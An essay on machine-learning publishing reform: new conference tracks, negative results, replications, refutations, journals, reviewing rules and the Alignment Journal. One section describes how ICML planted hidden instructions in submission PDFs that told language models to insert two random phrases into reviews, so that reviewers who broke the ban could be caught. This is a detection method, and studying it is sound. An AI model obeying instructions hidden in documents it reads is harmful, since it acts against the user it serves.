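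A new track may also give people another way to add a line to a CV. One sign is that the NeurIPS organisers, when deciding which papers to reject for AI writing, looked at authors with several single-author submissions, because such patterns "warranted additional scrutiny". A student who needs papers can write a position paper without any computing power. The tracks don't change the habit of counting papers, which is what makes an extra line valuable. It would help to know how many people who write position papers submit another in later years, and whether those whose papers are accepted publish fewer papers of other kinds or more in total.

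The most serious objection, in my view of the evidence so far, is not about the tracks' own papers at all.

A separate track can leave the main track unchanged or even narrow it. Main-track reviewers may feel free to reject a careful evaluation because another track now takes such work. NeurIPS says the wider scope of its evaluations track should attract some papers that authors used to send to the main track. Its position track may reject papers that clearly belong in another track. NeurIPS (2026) published example papers to help authors choose. It would send *Fairness Through Awareness*, a largely theoretical paper from 2011, to the evaluations track because its main contribution is a new measure of fairness. But it counts a recent critique of graph learning benchmarks as a position paper because the critique sets out an agenda for the field. A safety researcher with a critique of refusal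 tests could reasonably choose either track, and the paper may be rejected if the choice is wrong.

The main track has changed too, since its authors could choose among several contribution types in 2026. NeurIPS could test whether separate tracks make a difference by repeating its two-committee experiment with a sample of evaluation papers, sending each to reviewers from both the main track and the evaluations track. If both groups accepted the same papers about as often as two main-track committees do, the separate form and call would matter little after submission. If the evaluations reviewers accepted sound studies that the main-track reviewers rejected for lack of a new method, the separate track would be helping to get work published that the main track still undervalues.

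## Making room for negative results, refutations and replications

A negative result is a finding that an expected effect does not appear, a method does not work or a guarantee does not hold. It offers reviewers no new method or better benchmark score, so researchers who expect a rejection may never write it up. The published literature then gives a misleading picture of what people have tried.

### One success in twenty

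Suppose 20 groups independently try the same useless defence, and each runs a test with a 5% chance of making a useless method look effective. On average one group will get a positive result, and the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Suppose 20 groups test the same defence and one gets a positive result by chance. That group writes a paper and the other 19 move on. Anyone who searches the literature will find only the study that favours the defence, even though nobody has cheated.

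The harm from leaving negative results unpublished depends on how many groups try each method. Suppose that one method in ten works, and that a test detects a working method 80% of the time and wrongly passes a method that doesn't work 5% of the time. If a single group tries each method, nearly two-thirds of the methods with a published success work. If 20 groups try each method and one success is enough for a paper, only 15% do.

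A replication helps a great deal here, provided the replicators publish the result either way. A failed replication lowers the chance that the method works from 15% to 3.5%, while a successful one raises it to 73%. In this example, confirming the original finding should therefore change our minds more than contradicting it.

Leaving failures unpublished also wastes work, because other groups repeat them. If each attempt takes four months, the 19 unlucky groups have spent more than six years between them. The organisers of the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (2020), a workshop on language research, complained that researchers had no opportunity to learn what others had already tried. They thought their field's focus on benchmark gains made the problem worse.

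### The contribution types at NeurIPS

In 2026, NeurIPS asked main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types, which guide how reviewers apply the usual criteria. The table draws on NeurIPS's published guidelines and example papers.

| Type | Main contribution | Guidance to reviewers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | Anything that fits no other type better | New insight into existing methods counts as much as a new method | A model that divides images into segments |
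| Theory | Analysis and proofs | Don't penalise a lack of experiments | A proof that fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting it |
| Use-Inspired | An approach designed for a real-world need | Welcome unusual datasets, and expect comparisons with common methods from outside machine learning | Estimating the height of forest canopies |
| Concept & Feasibility | A highly novel idea, too broad to validate in one paper | Set a high bar for significance and originality | Capsule networks, a new design for neural networks |
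| Negative Results | Understanding a negative result | Set the same high bar, and expect deeper analysis | A proof that risk scores can't meet several standards of fairness at once |

Most papers should fall under General. Neither authors nor reviewers can change the type after submission, so a wrong choice is costly.

Safety researchers could use any of these types, but some fit awkwardly. A Use-Inspired paper has to start from the existing needs of people outside the conference, such as a hospital that wants a warning when a diagnostic model is unreliable. The future users of a system that nobody has built don't have such needs yet. The NeurIPS handbook describes a Concept & Feasibility paper as a risky idea "with preliminary results", but the reviewing guidelines leave partly supported ideas to workshops. An author who read only the handbook might submit too early.

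### Which negative results would pass

NeurIPS tells reviewers that a negative result must be more than an experiment that didn't work as its authors hoped. The paper must analyze the result more deeply, through proofs or careful experiments guided by a conjecture about the cause. The result must change how researchers approach an important question, though the authors needn't offer a remedy. It must also be surprising, meaning that it contradicts a popular belief. The guidelines give the example of a paper proving that a linear classifier can't separate classes with a nonlinear boundary, which could be rigorous, clear and important but would fail on originality because readers would already know or expect the result.

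Athalye and colleagues' 2018 study of ICLR defences would probably have passed. They explained why the defences seemed to work, many researchers relied on such defences, and the finding contradicted the published claims. The Google DeepMind team's result on sparse autoencoders contradicted the team's own prediction, so it is arguably surprising too.

The 2025 study in which all 12 language model defences failed is a harder case, because a reviewer who remembers the earlier failures might call the result unsurprising. If papers are judged by how surprising they are, another failure becomes harder to publish the more reliably defences fail, even though a company about to use the defence needs to know that it doesn't work.

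Other sound findings would clearly not qualify. Suppose a team trains a model on thousands of examples of honest answers, finds that it lies under pressure as often as before, and can't work out why. The paper would save other teams from trying the same thing, but it lacks the required analysis. A careful demonstration that people can get round a keyword filter by rephrasing their requests would fail because everyone expects that result. The category also doesn't cover the student who finds that a widely used safety test is sound, because that result is positive.

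There are good reasons to demand more evidence for surprising results. With the same test as before, if researchers have good reason to be 90% sure that a method works, there is still a 65% chance that it works after one failed test, so the failure is more likely to reflect bad luck than a bad method. If they had been only 50% sure, the chance would fall to 17%. A bug or poor tuning can also make a good method fail, and disappointing experiments are easy to produce in large numbers. I therefore think it is right to demand analysis of negative results, but not to demand that they be surprising, because that favours the results most likely to be wrong and then relies on reviewers to catch the errors.

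The category is also narrower than its name suggests. NeurIPS would send *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, a 2025 paper with negative results about medical systems, to the Evaluations and Datasets track because it focuses on experimental evaluation. Much of the negative evidence about safety methods also comes from experimental evaluation. NeurIPS does not appear to have released acceptance figures by type, so we can't yet tell how reviewers applied the standard.

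### Replications as a track

Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) at ICLR 2018. Participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported their results. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) recounts that the organisers came to think a paper is never simply reproducible or not, and encouraged participants to test specific claims in new settings. They also looked for ways to make the work count on a CV, since replications rarely score well on novelty. In 2023 they moved publication from ReScience, a specialist journal, to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a better-known journal with rolling review.

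The challenge became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) invites confirmations, partial replications and failed replications. A team that repeats a well-known safety experiment on newer models and gets the same result can therefore submit it to this track, but not under the Negative Results type.

TMLR must first accept the paper, and then the MLRC committee checks mainly that it fits the track. The papers remain TMLR publications and do not enter the NeurIPS proceedings. Authors can present them only at the main site in Sydney. NeurIPS planned to announce the selection on 7 October 2026. It has not said how many papers the earlier editions produced.

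The call covers claims published in leading conferences and journals since 2025. This keeps attention on current work but leaves out older findings that people still rely on. Under a strict reading, it also excludes claims that appeared only in company reports, preprints or forum posts, where much safety research is published.

Smaller challenges can focus on the weaknesses of one field. BlackboxNLP (2026), a workshop on interpreting language models, asks participants to test published results against stronger baselines, including random and trivial ones. Several interpretability methods became popular before anyone had compared them with such baselines.

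Software agents have made replication much easier. In a 19-day event in 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 ICML papers, about a third of those accepted. Hugging Face (2026) offered computing credits and prizes, and let participants choose their papers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Participants fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%.

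These figures don't show that 23% of ICML papers are wrong, because the sample was not random, some tests were small, and missing code or data hindered others. Independent teams also reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so one agent's failure to replicate a paper is weak evidence that the paper is wrong. When replications are easy to produce, conferences may not have enough people to decide which ones to believe.

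### Workshops for failed ideas

Workshops have a lower bar. The organisers of the best-known series, I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB), started it because they believed there is "more to machine learning research than tables with bold numbers" (papers usually print the best score in bold). In the 2020 call, they preferred papers that explained why a method had failed, but would also consider papers that only showed why the failure was interesting.

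ICBINB asked for submissions to its ICLR 2026 workshop to include a precise problem, a solution from the literature, the disappointing outcome with numbers, and an investigation of the reason. Authors had four pages, or two for a "tiny paper" that could omit some of these elements. The topics included failures of safety training and adversarial robustness. A team that can't fully explain why its honesty training failed could submit to this workshop. Surprise still helps, because one of the two awards goes to the most surprising negative result.

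The workshops publish far fewer papers than the conferences that host them. PMLR's *Proceedings on "I Can't Believe It's Not Better"* (2025) contains 14 papers, including one on how robust language models are as judges of safety. The programme in ICLR's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* (2026) lists 36 groups of authors, presumably one per paper, while the main conference accepted about 5,350 papers. Some workshop authors keep their papers out of the proceedings, so the proceedings may understate how much work people share at the workshops.

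In 2026 the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP began inviting authors to name the paper that had reported the original positive result, so that both groups of authors could discuss the failure.

### A track for refutations

In a 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Journals can publish corrections or retract a paper, but machine-learning conferences mostly leave both to the authors. Critics end up posting on social media or in places with few readers. One peer-reviewed critique of a famous paper on adversarial examples had 2% as many citations as the paper itself.

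The track would cover more than failed replications, because a reproducible result can still mislead. For example, several papers predicted that generative models would degrade when trained on earlier models' output. The experiments were sound, but they trained each model only on its predecessor's output. Later studies mixed in real data and found little or no degradation.

Schaeffer and colleagues want reviewers to ask whether a critique is rigorous, concerns a central claim of the original paper, helps future research, and matters to the field. They would reject critiques that only quibble over details or complain about missing credit. These criteria are also their main safeguard against easy publications, since finding a small mistake in a famous paper wouldn't be enough to get a critique accepted.

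Reviewers would protect the original authors by checking that those authors knew about the objections and had a chance to answer. The original authors might also take part in the review, possibly over several rounds. Double-blind review may be impossible if the evidence includes public exchanges between the two sides. The conference would link each accepted critique to the original paper, so that readers of one could find the other.

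One objection is that the main tracks already accept important critiques. In 2021 a paper questioning years of reported progress in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, won an award at NeurIPS. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such papers are harder to get accepted because many reviewers don't care about the work being criticized, and a few are connected to it. They acknowledge that their evidence is mostly anecdotal. Three of their five main examples of contested research involve critiques by their own co-authors, so they know the difficulties first-hand, but the examples aren't a neutral sample.

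A refutation can also be wrong. Critics of *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a proposed defence against adversarial attacks, first claimed that it was not robust, then found errors in their experiments and revised the claim. A formal track would have given the mistaken first version more authority. A reply from the original authors might expose such an error, but it could also start a long argument that reviewers have no time to settle.

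The proposal relies on the same overworked reviewers whose mistakes it is meant to correct, but checking a suspected flaw identified in a critique is easier than finding one. I am more worried about what critics would choose to check. Reviewers would give more credit for overturning widespread beliefs about influential papers, so critics would have little reason to examine an obscure safety test that a regulator uses. Students might also hesitate to criticise people who could later review their papers or job applications.

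Robustness research would probably benefit least from the track, since a successful attack is dramatic enough to get into the main track. Critiques of interpretability methods or safety tests are less dramatic, so they might benefit more. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* (2026) lists a call for reproducibility papers but none for refutations.

### Accepting a study before its results

Registered reports deal with the missing failures more directly. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan and explain any departures. If all 20 groups in the opening example had published this way, readers would see one success and 19 failures, and could easily conclude that the defence was useless.

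Reviewing studies before they are run would suit a student who wants to check a widely used safety test. Reviewers would judge whether the question mattered and whether the study could answer it, and the student would have an accepted paper even if the test turned out to be sound. Studies with human volunteers would also fit well, because they are slow and expensive to repeat and reviewers could suggest improvements before the study begins.

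Fast-changing models are an obstacle that researchers can work around. If review takes four months, a company may have replaced the model named in the plan. Researchers could instead register a rule for choosing models, such as the three most capable ones available on the day the study starts. They could also use models that anyone can download, since a company can't withdraw those from people who already have a copy.

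It is harder to make sure that researchers haven't already seen the results. A medical trial takes years, but someone with access to a public model can run an experiment in an afternoon and then write the plan as if they hadn't run it. Reviewers could ask for tests on models that don't exist yet or on data that a third party keeps secret until the plan is final.

The format also suits some safety research badly, because an attacker has to adapt to a defence and an interpretability researcher may not know what to look for until it appears. A team testing a defence could still register how many hours it will spend on attacks, what will count as a success and when it will stop. Conferences would also have to change their calendars, since they now review the plan and the results together. A journal with rolling review could more easily review them separately, and the Alignment Journal already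 seeks negative results.

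## Journals, rolling review and limits on submissions

Journals with rolling review set no deadline for finishing a study, and some journals have also changed what reviewers look for. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which began in 2022, asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would want to know the findings. Reviewers don't have to decide whether the method is new or the result matters to the whole field.

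These questions suit the student who finds that a widely used safety test is sound, because people who use the test would want to know.

The questions also change how authors can respond to criticism. Suppose a team claims that its filter stops jailbreaks, and a reviewer points out that the team tested it against only five known attacks. At a conference, narrowing the claim makes the paper look less significant and so easier to reject. At TMLR, the team can limit its claim to those five attacks, and the paper is acceptable if some readers care about them. But acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's importance, so readers and hiring committees have to judge that for themselves.

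Authors submit anonymously. An action editor, whose job resembles an area chair's, recruits three reviewers. The reviewers have two weeks to review a paper of ordinary length, and their reviews are public. The authors then reply and can revise the paper during a discussion of at least two weeks. After that, the reviewers make recommendations and the editor decides. The process should take about two months, compared with 20 weeks from upload to decision at NeurIPS 2026.

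TMLR's two-month review time is a target, though, and a journal has no conference date to meet, so a late reviewer can delay the decision. But a paper that keeps being rejected can spend a year going from one conference to the next, so a TMLR review that took six months could still be quicker.

Journal authors used to go without a conference audience. NeurIPS (2026) has a Journal Track for them, which will present 88 papers in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris in December. Of these, 64 come from TMLR, 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*. They include a method for detecting poisoned training data and a study of circuit discovery, an interpretability technique. But the main track accepted more than 50 times as many papers in 2025, so few journal authors can count on a place.

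### Rolling review in language research

Language researchers have separated reviewing from acceptance. Since 2021, they have been able to send papers to ACL Rolling Review, a service of the Association for Computational Linguistics, instead of to a particular conference. Reviewers assess the paper and a senior colleague summarises their views. The authors can then submit the paper and its reviews to a conference such as ACL or EMNLP, or revise the paper for another round, often with the same reviewers.

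Reusing reviews when a paper is resubmitted could save a lot of work. If authors submit each paper 2.3 times on average and get three new reviewers each time, a paper needs about seven reviews. Using the first set for every attempt would reduce that to three, but the real saving is smaller because reviewers have to reread revised papers.

Keeping the same reviewers also makes the results of resubmission less random, which reduces the advantage of people who send out many weak papers. However, careless reviews can stay with a good paper from one conference to the next. The service works in cycles, so authors who want to present at a particular conference still rush to make the last cycle before it.

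### Caps and fees

In 2025, the computer-vision conference CVPR capped submissions at 25 papers per author, far more than a student could write. A cap low enough to reduce submissions would mainly affect the heads of large groups, whose names appear on their students' papers. If a professor's eight students each write one paper and the cap is five, three of them would have to miss the conference or submit without the professor's name.

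A submission fee makes authors pay for some of the reviewers' time. In 2026 IJCAI, a general AI conference, introduced a $100 fee for papers whose authors also appear on another submission. If a strong paper has a 50% chance of acceptance and a weak one 15%, a $100 fee amounts to $200 per acceptance for strong papers and $667 for weak ones. The higher cost for weak papers is the right incentive, but the difference is small compared with the cost of the research. The Alignment Journal, a new safety journal, estimates that a typical American paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, mostly in salaries. A $100 fee would matter more to someone without a grant, or to someone who produces papers almost for free with a language model.

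### Reviewing duties at ICML

According to Agarwal and colleagues, ICML 2026 required authors to nominate a qualified "reciprocal reviewer" for every paper. Anyone with four or more submissions also had to review or help run the conference. ICML allowed exemptions from both duties. Reviewers who neglected their work could lose all their own submissions, while the best quarter of reviewers got free registration.

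If each paper nominates one reviewer, there are roughly enough reviewers for all the submissions. ICML's published figures imply about 80,000 reviews, or a little over three per paper, so each nominee would have to write three or four. But people who review because their own paper depends on it have more reason to submit a review than to read the paper closely.

Under the rule against thinly sliced work, all of an author's ICML submissions count as prior work for one another. Authors must cite and discuss their related submissions in each paper and supply anonymous copies, so that reviewers can see how much each paper adds. For serious abuse, the chairs may reject every submission from anyone who co-wrote the offending paper, even a group leader who knew nothing about the abuse. Group leaders therefore have a reason to check what is submitted under their names, but a student can also have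 a sound paper rejected because a co-author broke the rules on another. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* adds that the organisers will keep a list of people who broke the rules and may share it with other conferences and journals that ask.

Submissions to ICML doubled in the year these rules took effect, but they might have grown even more without them. A conference that introduces a cap could get better evidence by comparing authors who exceeded it the year before with authors who were just below it. If only the first group then submitted fewer papers, the cap probably had an effect. The organisers would also need to check whether the missing papers went to another conference.

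### ICML's trap for AI-written reviews

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how ICML caught reviewers who broke its ban on using language models. A second ICML policy let reviewers use the models to understand a paper and polish a review. Every reviewer under the ban had chosen it or said that either policy was fine.

The organisers made a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, for language models to include both phrases in the review. The chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer is very unlikely to use both by accident. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 0.0001.

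ICML found that 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, broke the rules. They came from 506 reviewers, 398 of whom were the reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected the 497 papers that depended on them. It deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a language model for more than half of their reviews. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, and other papers lost a reviewer and needed a new one.

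In tests before the deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. But the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so it probably caught only careless reviewers. The organisers were enforcing a promise, which is easier to check than the quality of a review, and they made no claim about whether the flagged reviews were bad. ICLR based its 2026 policy on disclosure instead, and rejected papers whose authors had used language models extensively without saying so.

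### Recht's objection

Ben Recht thinks that this kind of enforcement makes a bad system worse. In *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, he starts with the survey behind the two policies. ICML sent it to 500 reviewers and 74 replied. Even if those 74 were a random sample, a result near 50% would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, and people with strong views were probably more likely to answer. (He also writes that ICML rejected every paper by a reviewer who broke the ban. By the organisers' account, it rejected only papers for which that person was the reciprocal reviewer.)

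He mainly argues that every new rule makes reviewing more mechanical. Language models are good at mechanical work, so more rules give reviewers more reason to use them, and the organisers respond with further rules. He expects reviewers to check for hidden marks next time. He contrasts this with the small committees that once met in person to discuss every paper submitted to a computer-science conference.

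Recht is right that catching 795 reviews did little for the other 99%. The rest of his argument is harder to assess, because nobody has measured whether rules make reviewers less thoughtful. The old committees also could not handle a modern conference. At five minutes per paper, a committee would need about 257 eight-hour days to discuss ICML's 24,661 submissions. His preferred kind of review therefore requires much smaller venues, and he does not say how researchers would move to them, except to suggest that a solution may have to arise spontaneously.

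In a comment on his post, a young researcher who started out in India wrote that people there still treat a paper at NeurIPS or ICML as a high honour, and counted only about ten papers from Indian universities at NeurIPS 2025. Researchers at famous laboratories can dismiss the conferences and still find work, but someone without those connections has few other credentials that employers abroad would recognise.

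### What the Alignment Journal is for

The Alignment Journal is an attempt at a smaller venue for research on how to make advanced AI systems pursue human values. Its founders argue that no existing outlet serves this work well. They say traditional journals are slow and lack expertise in the literature, while machine-learning conferences overemphasise short-term capabilities and have reviewers who are "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated". They add that workshops filter papers poorly and offer no formal publication, and that only the most popular forum posts get close expert attention.

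The founders have a journal to promote, but their judgements fit some of the evidence on conferences, including the small number of conference papers on the theory of rational agents. Experts disagree about the value of that theory, so even a real gap may not be important.

*The Alignment Journal* opened to all authors in October 2026, as planned, after a period of inviting selected papers. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced the opening in the journal on 22 October. At the time, it listed four papers under review. One identifies when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI system's actions even though each reviewer may be misaligned. Another surveys the limitations of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent systems. The four papers needed nine reviewers between them and had three.

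### Paying and naming reviewers

The journal pays its reviewers. The founders proposed this formula as a starting point, in dollars:

payment = q × (100 + 20 × pages) + 100 × weeks early + 300 for writing the reviewer abstract

Here q is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, and "early" means before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper that arrives a week early earns $600. An excellent one that arrives two weeks early earns $1,500 if the reviewer also writes the abstract.

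The founders consider it reasonable to pay reviewers about $3,000 per paper, or 1.5% to 6% of what they estimate a paper costs to produce. At that rate, ICML would have paid reviewers about $74 million in 2026, so the scheme suits a small journal better than a large conference.

ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, offered to pay reviewers for its proceedings, at a cost of about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer authors after the conference. The trial is weak evidence that money speeds up reviewing, because the conference's deadlines may explain the early promptness and the organisers had not yet paid anyone when they described the trial.

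Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper. If the journal accepts it, their names become public by default. One of them also writes a "reviewer abstract", now called a review summary, which appears beside the authors' abstract. It describes what the paper contributes, what readers should be careful about and who would benefit from reading it. The reviewer must describe any weakness specifically instead of calling something weak. Authors don't have to endorse the summary, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't agree on the wording.

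The example summaries from ODYSSEY are more informative than an acceptance. One, of a paper on decision theory, warns that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics may be disappointed. Another, of a paper on a model of how general abilities emerge in AI systems, points out that nothing in the model learns and that nobody knows which parameter values are realistic. A hiring committee could learn a lot from such a summary without reading the paper. But the journal publishes summaries only for accepted papers, so the reasons for a rejection stay private.

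Unlike ICML, the journal planned to let authors and reviewers use language models freely. It may also give reviewers a report from a specialised AI service, but probably only after they have posted their own reviews, so that the AI report doesn't shape the whole discussion.

### Correctness, insight and value

The Alignment Journal judges papers on three criteria.

- **Correctness** means that the claims deserve belief, and that authors give serious caveats a prominent place, such as the abstract.
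- **Insight** means that the paper improves our principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score does not usually count, and strict novelty isn't always necessary.
- **Value** means that the paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

TMLR's second question is whether a paper would interest some of its readers. This is a much lower standard than being the most valuable thing to read next, since a reader may be interested in hundreds of papers.

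A submission should also make a claim whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The editors therefore reject some kinds of paper without review, including benchmark and dataset papers, evaluations of model capabilities or tendencies that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance, training techniques judged mainly by performance, and attacks or defences that don't engage with theory. They also turn away interpretability papers that report findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

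The objection is that these rules exclude useful work. A study that tests whether current models can help someone build a biological weapon would probably be rejected at the first step, although that subject came second in O'Brien and colleagues' expert survey. A list of successful attacks on a company's filter would probably be rejected there too, though the company might need it more urgently than a theorem. The student who checked a safety test could get accepted only by drawing a general lesson about when such tests are valid. The founders have no plans yet to publish replications.

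The editors can reply that such papers have other outlets, including the evaluations track at NeurIPS. A journal with eight senior editors can't cover everything, and it welcomes rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems. This is a good answer while the journal is small. If it became the most prestigious place to publish alignment research, its rules would push students from testing towards theory, much as conference rules push them towards new methods. Some students might also add theorems that contribute nothing to their papers.

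### Risks the founders admit

Paying reviewers could cause problems. Reviewers may resent an editor's judgement of their work, or suspect that a favourable review pays better. Editors may reward their friends. Outsiders may see the payments as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some reviewers, including many government employees and foreign students on certain visas, can't accept payment, so the founders intend to let them direct it to a charity. Paying by the page also gives an editor with a limited budget a reason to prefer short papers, though the founders think long papers should have to justify the extra work.

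The most awkward criticism for this field is that the journal appears to circulate charitable money, because critics already complain that AI safety researchers share funders and friends. The journal's first year of funding comes from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, with further support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its editors partly offset this concern, as they include Andrew Saxe, a neuroscientist at University College London, and Benjamin Van Roy, an engineer at Stanford and Google DeepMind. Any researcher can also volunteer to review a listed paper, which brings in people the editors don't know but may attract authors' allies.

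Listing papers publicly has a drawback, because readers can infer a rejection when a paper disappears from the list. The founders say most of the feedback they received on this was positive. People who dislike the idea may submit elsewhere.

### Safety venues with other tastes

Much of the work the Alignment Journal turns away would suit the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), first held in 2023. SaTML accepts research on attacks, defences and privacy, as well as position papers and papers that organise existing knowledge.

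AAAI, a large general AI conference, opened a special track on alignment for its 2026 meeting. Language Log's *Alignment* quotes the invitation, which asked for work on understanding and reducing the risks of increasingly capable systems. The first topic was how to model the preferences of a diverse range of people and align systems with them. An experiment on training a model from people's ratings would fit that topic even without a theorem.

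| Venue | What it looks for | When authors can submit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TMLR | Machine-learning papers with well-supported claims that interest some readers | Any time |
| Alignment Journal | Theory and concepts, and experiments that test them | Any time |
| SaTML | Security, privacy and trustworthiness, including attacks and defences | Once a year |
| AAAI-26 alignment track | Risks from AI systems, and methods for aligning them with human values | By 1 August 2025 |

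According to AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment*, authors learned of first-round rejections six weeks after the deadline and of final decisions after 14 weeks. That is faster than NeurIPS, and an early rejection lets authors move on sooner. But the track had a single deadline, so it changed which subjects were welcome more than it changed the pace of work.

### Why Distill stopped

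New venues can also be hard to sustain. From 2017, the journal *Distill* published machine learning articles with interactive diagrams, including some of the best-known early work on interpretability. In July 2021 its editors, who were volunteers, announced a one-year hiatus that might continue indefinitely. The difficulties of running the journal had contributed to burnout, and they had come to doubt that a journal was better than authors publishing on their own websites.

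The founders of the Alignment Journal have taken some of this into account. They don't plan to support interactive articles, because they think the work would outweigh the benefit. They were prepared to start with plain PDFs, and they have hired people to handle software and operations. The journal may be more useful to authors than a personal website, since it offers expert review and a publication that universities recognise.

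The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers but planned not to pay its editors, although the editors of *Distill* burned out. Editors have to find suitable reviewers, judge the quality of their reports and settle disputes over the summaries. Staff and software can take over some of this, but more submissions will still mean more unpaid work for the editors. The journal has announced a main funder only for its first year.
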